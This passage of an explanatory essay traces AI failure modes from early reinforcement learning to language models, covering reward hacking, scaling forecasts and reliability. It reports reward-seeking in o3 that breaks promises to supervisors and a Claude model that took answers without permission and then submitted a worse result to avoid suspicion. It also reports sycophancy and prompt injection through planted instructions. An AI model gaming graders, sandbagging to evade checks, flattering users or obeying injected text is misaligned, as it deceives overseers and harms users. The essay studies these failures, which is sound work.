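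The other well-known precedent is a simulated cyclist. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell recounted the following year that the program at one stage received a reward for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. If the reward is one point per meter gained, a lap that takes the bicycle 60 meters closer to a distant goal and then 60 meters farther away earns 60 points, and the program can repeat it forever.

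Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards avoid this. The designer gives every situation s a rating Φ(s), and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the program discounts later rewards. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, the lap earns 60 and then loses 60, for a total of zero. They proved that extra rewards of this form never change which behavior is best. The proof doesn't help when the main reward is wrong, because the best behavior is then the wrong one.

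Grader gaming had a clear description in 1983 and a partial theory by 1999, both from outside the debate over whether neural networks were reliable. The networks in that debate mostly learned from fixed examples with known answers, and such a network can change its score only by changing its answers.

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking (also called grader gaming) from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high score and acts accordingly. H59, the cyclist, and a game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points were all reward hacking, but none of them had a concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, it may notice that it could cheat on a programming test, but write an honest solution only because it expects the grader to catch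 cheating.

This second kind of behavior is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these models apart by training two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped the preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

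They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version of the model broke fewer promises than the early one. A model that had simply become more willing to break promises would have broken more in both conditions, so the late version's behavior depended much more on the grader. In 14 programming tests, authorities disagreed about style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. On these tests, the model's preference for the grader also tended to grow during training, while its preferences between two authorities that weren't graders changed comparatively little.

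The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these rates don't describe the o3 that the public used. They also come from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested that.

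There is a general reason to expect the effect, however. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common, and any trait that tends to accompany high scores becomes more common with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to study natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with the growth factor,

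where an attempt's growth factor is its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose a model considers the grader in 20% of its attempts. If one training step multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95, the share rises to 24% (0.2 × 1.2). After ten such steps it would be 72%. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that went with good actions spread even though the reward never mentioned them.

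The tendency to consider the grader has an advantage over most such traits because, as *Physics of RL* points out, it always favors high reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait spread. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking, because following the grader works in many environments, and argue that more varied training may not remove it. Variety solved the problem in the tank photographs example because enough pictures from elsewhere made brightness a worse guide than shape. But no training example can make the grader's preference a worse guide to the score, because the grader sets the score.

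Nobody could have observed reward-seeking in 1995, because it requires a model that represents its grader. Language models can learn about graders from their training text. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Eurisko's H59 could not have done this, even though it had access to all of the program's code.

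### Flattery and planted instructions

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of language models to excessively agree with, flatter or validate users. The study tested models on posts in which people described something they had done that most human readers thought was wrong. The models endorsed the poster in 51% of these cases on average, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. An earlier version of the study (Cheng, 2025) reported that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

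A likely cause of sycophancy is that developers train models on human approval, and people often approve of agreement. This would make it a form of grader gaming in which the grader is a person. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' ratings had probably contributed.

Researchers could have predicted by 1997 that a network trained on users' ratings would learn to flatter them. In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass gave 41 people different kinds of feedback from a computer and found that flattery made them rate the computer more highly, even when they knew the flattery had nothing to do with their work. Designers had also built deference into programs. Lenat wrote that Eurisko simulated "being a quite subservient program" for mathematicians, who disliked a program that kept control. In both cases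 a person had decided that the program should please its users, but a small network that chose among ten stock replies and learned from users' ratings would have drifted toward the flattering ones on its own. It could not have tailored the flattery to what a user believes, which takes a language model.

Models can also fail by obeying instructions planted in the text they process. An assistant that summarizes email receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and processes all of it with the same weights. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the model may obey it. Training can teach a model to give such instructions lower priority, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. In the 2026 experiments on hardware faults, one undamaged model obeyed planted instructions 31% of the time.

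A language model can follow procedures written in text, so an attacker's text can act as a program. No early network could have failed this way. ALVINN could mistake a road sign for part of the road, but it could not read the sign and follow its instructions. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that a network's connections are its program, which would leave no room for a program in the input.

Computer security researchers had described the general problem, though. In 1988 Norman Hardy wrote about a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The first widespread virus hidden in word-processor documents appeared in 1995, and it worked because the software ran commands in files that people thought contained only text.

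### Old failures under new names

One could argue from much older work that little here is new. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target, and the management scholar Steven Kerr described organizations that reward one thing while hoping for another. On this view, H59, the cyclist, the flattering chatbot and the promise-breaking version of o3 are all cases where a high score no longer meant that the system was doing what the score was meant to reward. Adversarial examples are confident errors on inputs unlike the training data, and planted instructions exploit what security experts call a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. If so, the early researchers' mistake was to ignore neighboring fields, since economists, security experts and reinforcement learning researchers had the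 relevant ideas.

The resemblance is real, but it is easier to see in hindsight. Goodhart's observation applies to every imperfect score, so no one in 1995 could have used it to predict which scores would fail or how badly. An old explanation deserves more credit if it also accounts for the details of the new failure. The explanation behind network inversion does not, because it locates the errors in the wrong place. Lenat's explanation accounts for a model that tampers with its own tests, but not for a model whose honesty depends on what it has read about its grader.

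Another way to check whether these failures are new is to see whether old remedies would fix them. Ng and colleagues' formula would have stopped the cyclist from riding in circles, and protecting the code did stop H59. Security engineers keep commands apart from data, but that is impractical for an assistant that must understand what it reads to be useful. Protected code would not have helped with the late version of o3 either, because the model broke its promises without touching the grader.

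## Whether failures of large systems can be forecast from small ones

Early researchers had only small networks to study when they tried to predict how large ones would fail. In 1988 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert argued that small networks were a poor guide. They made the argument in an epilogue to the reissue of *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on networks with a single layer of weights. The epilogue discussed the networks their rivals were training by backpropagation.

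### The dispute of 1988

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, repeated the epilogue's main points for a general audience. The argument has three premises:

1. The new networks had succeeded only on "toy-sized problems".
2. Nobody had a theory showing that they would do as well on problems of realistic size.
3. Backpropagation is a kind of hill-climbing, a search that improves a solution by small steps. Hill-climbing works on easy problems but usually becomes impractical on larger and more complex ones.

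Minsky and Papert concluded that success on a small problem was no reason to expect success on a large one.

Minsky and Papert took their examples from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who had trained a network to tell whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, were different. It needed 2,232 training steps to learn only four cases. Another network, which had to tell whether an odd number of its four inputs were 1, needed 45,200. The first problem is the two-input version of the second, so two extra inputs multiplied the training by about 20. If every further pair did the same, ten inputs would take more than 300 million steps, but Minsky and Papert did not make this extrapolation. They asked whether 45,200 steps was a good or a bad result, and answered that nobody could tell without knowing why the network needed so many.

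Minsky and Papert preferred proofs to trends. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they warned of limits "that will assert themselves as soon as the small model is scaled up", and gave an example they could prove. In it, a device has many detectors, each covering a small patch of a drawing. The device adds up their weighted outputs and reports "connected" if the total is above zero. Suppose a long drawing is in two separate pieces, and changing either its left end or its right end joins them, but changing both separates them again. No choice of weights classifies all four versions correctly, because no detector covers both ends.

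Suppose the total for the original drawing is −1. Changing the left end alone must raise the total above zero, say by adding 2, and so must changing the right end alone. No detector covers both ends, so making both changes gives −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, and the device wrongly classifies the drawing as connected. Adding more detectors of the same width doesn't help. We can use this argument to forecast a failure at every size, but only for devices that meet its assumptions.

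Rumelhart and colleagues conceded in 1986 that backpropagation could get stuck or take too long, but they reported that in their simulations it had found a solution "in virtually every case". They could also point to NETtalk, a network with about 18,000 connections that learned to pronounce English text. It reached 95% accuracy on its training words and 78% on further text from the same speaker. Minsky later acknowledged in an interview that the meaning of "efficient" had changed. In the 1960s it meant a few thousand trials, but by the time of the interview a million was "not so bad".

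Minsky and Papert were right that hill-climbing would become impractical for their own example, parity. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks to tell whether an odd number of inputs in an unknown subset were 1. With about 30 inputs, training made no visible progress, because backpropagation moves the weights in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct, and the difference shrinks exponentially as inputs are added. But hill-climbing remained practical for recognizing photographs and predicting text, where a partly correct solution usually points toward a better one.

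Minsky and Papert's argument that success on a toy problem is weak evidence about large networks also applies to failure, and several early warnings were based on small networks that failed. Papert knew how unreliable intuition was here. He recalled that he and Minsky sometimes struggled for years to prove a conjecture about even the simplest networks, or to discover that it was seriously flawed. Yet in 1969 they had published an "intuitive judgement" that extending their subject to networks with more layers would be "sterile", without the analysis they later demanded of others.

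In *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, Bottou (2017) thinks it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers had missed, and suspects that deep learning researchers are still missing it. The outline of Bottou's 2015 talk, *Perceptrons Revisited*, connects the book with building on the work of others and with foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. A sentence from 1969 fits these models well: "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". A pretrained model brings far more structure to a new task than a toy network that started with random weights. This is one reason neither the successes nor the failures of toy networks had to carry over.

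### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Researchers can now test the question of 1988 directly by measuring a failure in small models and checking whether the trend continues in larger ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest for tasks on which language models do worse as the computation spent on training them grows. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but none of the larger prizes. The models covered five orders of magnitude in training computation, and some were private to keep participants from tailoring tasks to the models they could access. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were not simply mislabeled.

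McKenzie and colleagues suspected four causes:

| Suspected cause | Example | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the instructions | Memo Trap: finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | Write "fonder" |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Modus Tollens: if John has a pet, it is a dog, and he has no dog, so does he have no pet? | Reject the valid conclusion |
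| An easier task resembles the real one | Sig Figs: round 93,786.33378597 to two significant digits | Keep two decimal places |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect: judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which wise bets won | Judge by whether the bet won |

Since the contest looked for bad trends, it shows that they exist but not how common they are.

On one winning task, Prompt Injection, a forecaster who had studied only small models would have erred in the opposite direction, by predicting further improvement. The task requires a model to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions in them. Models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, because they were learning to copy the pattern. Beyond that they got worse, apparently because they had become good enough at following instructions to follow the planted ones too.

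### Extending a trend line

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion weights, on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell and then rose again as the models grew (U-shaped scaling), and on one it improved at every size.

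The table gives PaLM's accuracy on four of the tasks. Each model has roughly eight times as many weights as the next smaller one. The forecast comes from fitting a straight line to the accuracies of the three smaller models, treating the steps in size as equal.

| Task | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | Forecast for 540 billion | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sig Figs | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 21.1% | 59.9% |
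| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 16.1% | 40.2% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 49.5% | 44.1% |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 30.9% | 36.7% |

For Sig Figs, the average accuracy of the three smaller models is 35.1%, and the line falls by 7.0 points per step. The largest model is two steps beyond the middle one, so the forecast is 35.1 − 14.0 = 21.1%, which is 39 points too low. For Redefine, where the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, the same method was off by only 5 points. A forecaster could not have used the size of the earlier decline to tell which line to trust, since accuracy had fallen by 14.0 points on Sig Figs and 14.8 on Redefine.

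Wei and colleagues offer a speculative explanation, which they did not test. Each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Suppose that a model choosing between two answers does the real task in a fraction t of cases, does the distractor in a fraction d, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is then

t + (1 − t − d)/2 = (1 + t − d)/2.

A small model that can do neither scores 50%. A medium-sized one with d = 0.6 and t = 0 scores 20%, and a large one with d = 0.1 and t = 0.8 scores 85%. Accuracy below 50% therefore indicates that the model has learned the wrong thing. Forecasting the turn from falling to rising accuracy would require measuring t separately before it became large, which accuracy alone doesn't allow.

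The largest PaLM model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, so a reversed trend does not mean the problem is solved. The classification also involved some judgment. Wei and colleagues counted Prompt Injection among the four remaining cases of inverse scaling, although its loss fell from 2.2 to 1.7 between the two largest models. The smallest model's loss was 0.3.

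McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had not recovered. But on Memo Trap, where PaLM had started to recover, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

The direction of a trend can also depend on how researchers prompt the model. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the four remaining tasks no longer showed inverse scaling. When the example also included the reasoning, all sizes of PaLM scored above 99% on Modus Tollens. On Sig Figs, however, including the reasoning lowered the largest model's score from 72.8% to 32.5%.

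Inverse scaling still occurs on ordinary tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 115 of 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks, with the share ranging from 3.9% to 11.3% by benchmark. On these 115, models with up to 10 billion weights averaged 66.1% and larger ones 41.5%. Choosing problems by their results exaggerates this gap, because some of the small models' successes will have been luck. The paper also reports that limiting the length of answers can reverse the ranking, so at least part of the failure seems to come from how large models answer rather than from what they can do.

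### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Trend lines also fail to predict performance that stays near zero and then jumps. In another paper, published in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, which small models lack and large ones have. If large models can gain abilities without warning, they can presumably also gain new ways to fail.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p²⁰, which is 12% at p = 0.90, 36% at p = 0.95 and 82% at p = 0.99. At p = 0.70 it is 0.08%, so a 100-problem test would probably record no successes, even though the model gets most of the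 steps right.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using GPT-3 models on arithmetic. As the models grew, their scores jumped sharply when only fully correct answers counted, but improved steadily when scoring was based on the number of wrong symbols. With more test problems, even the small models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which requires an exact match with the correct answer.

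This makes some jumps predictable, because a forecaster can extend the smooth curve for p and calculate p²⁰. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI similarly predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The GPT-4 report cited Hindsight Neglect as an ability that remained hard to predict.

Progress on single steps isn't always smooth, however. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave credit for gradual improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice results are also hard to forecast, because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the particular wrong options as well as the right one, and the probabilities of wrong options can rise with size too. Whatever its cause,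 the jump is real to someone who relies on the whole 20-step task.

### Whether reliability keeps up with ability

A model with high average accuracy can still be unreliable. If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a model that gets 99% of steps right fails 18% of 20-step tasks. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, measures ability by a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about 15 minutes for 80% success.

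Toby Ord showed in 2025 that a simple model explains much of this difference. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate on a task of length t is

2^(−t/H),

where H is the 50% horizon. For 80% success, t is then 0.32H, and for 99% it is 0.0145H. With H = 59 minutes, these are about 19 minutes and 51 seconds. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizons for 50% and 80% success grew at nearly the same rate. By this measure reliability did keep pace with ability, although the tasks that a model could complete 99% of the time remained very short.

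Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, they found that gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measured reliability separately from average success, looking at consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent's failures can be predicted, and how much harm those failures do. Two agents can have the same average success but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and the other succeeds on every task 80% of the time, the second has only a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row (0.8⁵).

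The two findings are compatible because a model can complete longer tasks at a fixed success rate and still vary from run to run or fail when someone rewords the request. Forecasters therefore have to specify which kind of reliability they are predicting.

### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare for a test to catch. A developer might try a few thousand requests before releasing a model that will receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case. It estimates the probability that each test request will produce a failure, instead of recording whether it did. For a particular harmful answer, the method can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, even when it is far too small to observe by repeated sampling.

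They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. The theory of extreme values, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of rare floods, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) ≈ b − aψ.

The method fits the constants a and b to the highest scores in a small test. It then sets the share of requests scoring above ψ to 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the most dangerous of n requests: ψ = (b + ln n)/a.

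By this formula, every tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the line gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ for the worst request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst request in 10,000, 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000, and 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 32%, for the worst in a million. A test in which no request had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure can therefore imply that some user will find a request that causes a failure about a third of the time.

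Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other behaviors, and forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had used to fit it. For dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts of the worst request's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to set a precise limit.

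The method addresses a narrower question than Minsky and Papert's. It extrapolates from a few requests to many for the same model, so it doesn't forecast what a larger model will do. It also assumes that later requests resemble the test requests. This assumption fails when an attacker learns from each refusal or new users ask different questions. Finally, someone has to name a behavior before measuring its probability, so the method can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

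### How accurate past predictions about AI were

Most forecasts about AI have relied on expert judgment instead of a fitted curve. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases. One was the prediction in the 1955 Dartmouth conference proposal that ten scientists would make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The study found that experts were generally overconfident and that their judgment about when AI would arrive was unreliable. Hubert Dreyfus did comparatively well with a 1965 critique in which he predicted that the AI programs of the time would run into difficulties.

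Armstrong and Sotala had collected 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. More than a third put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and current predictions looked much like earlier ones that had already failed.

Forecasters have since tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6% on average, and people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

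These scores measure what AI systems can do. Forecasts of how they will fail have a much shorter record, but one exercise covered both. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark results for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7%, and it scored 50.3%. They also expected the best classifier to identify 70.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly after an attacker had altered the pixels, and it identified 66.6%. The second error is small and covers a single year, but it shows that people who greatly underestimated progress in ability could still overestimate progress in robustness.
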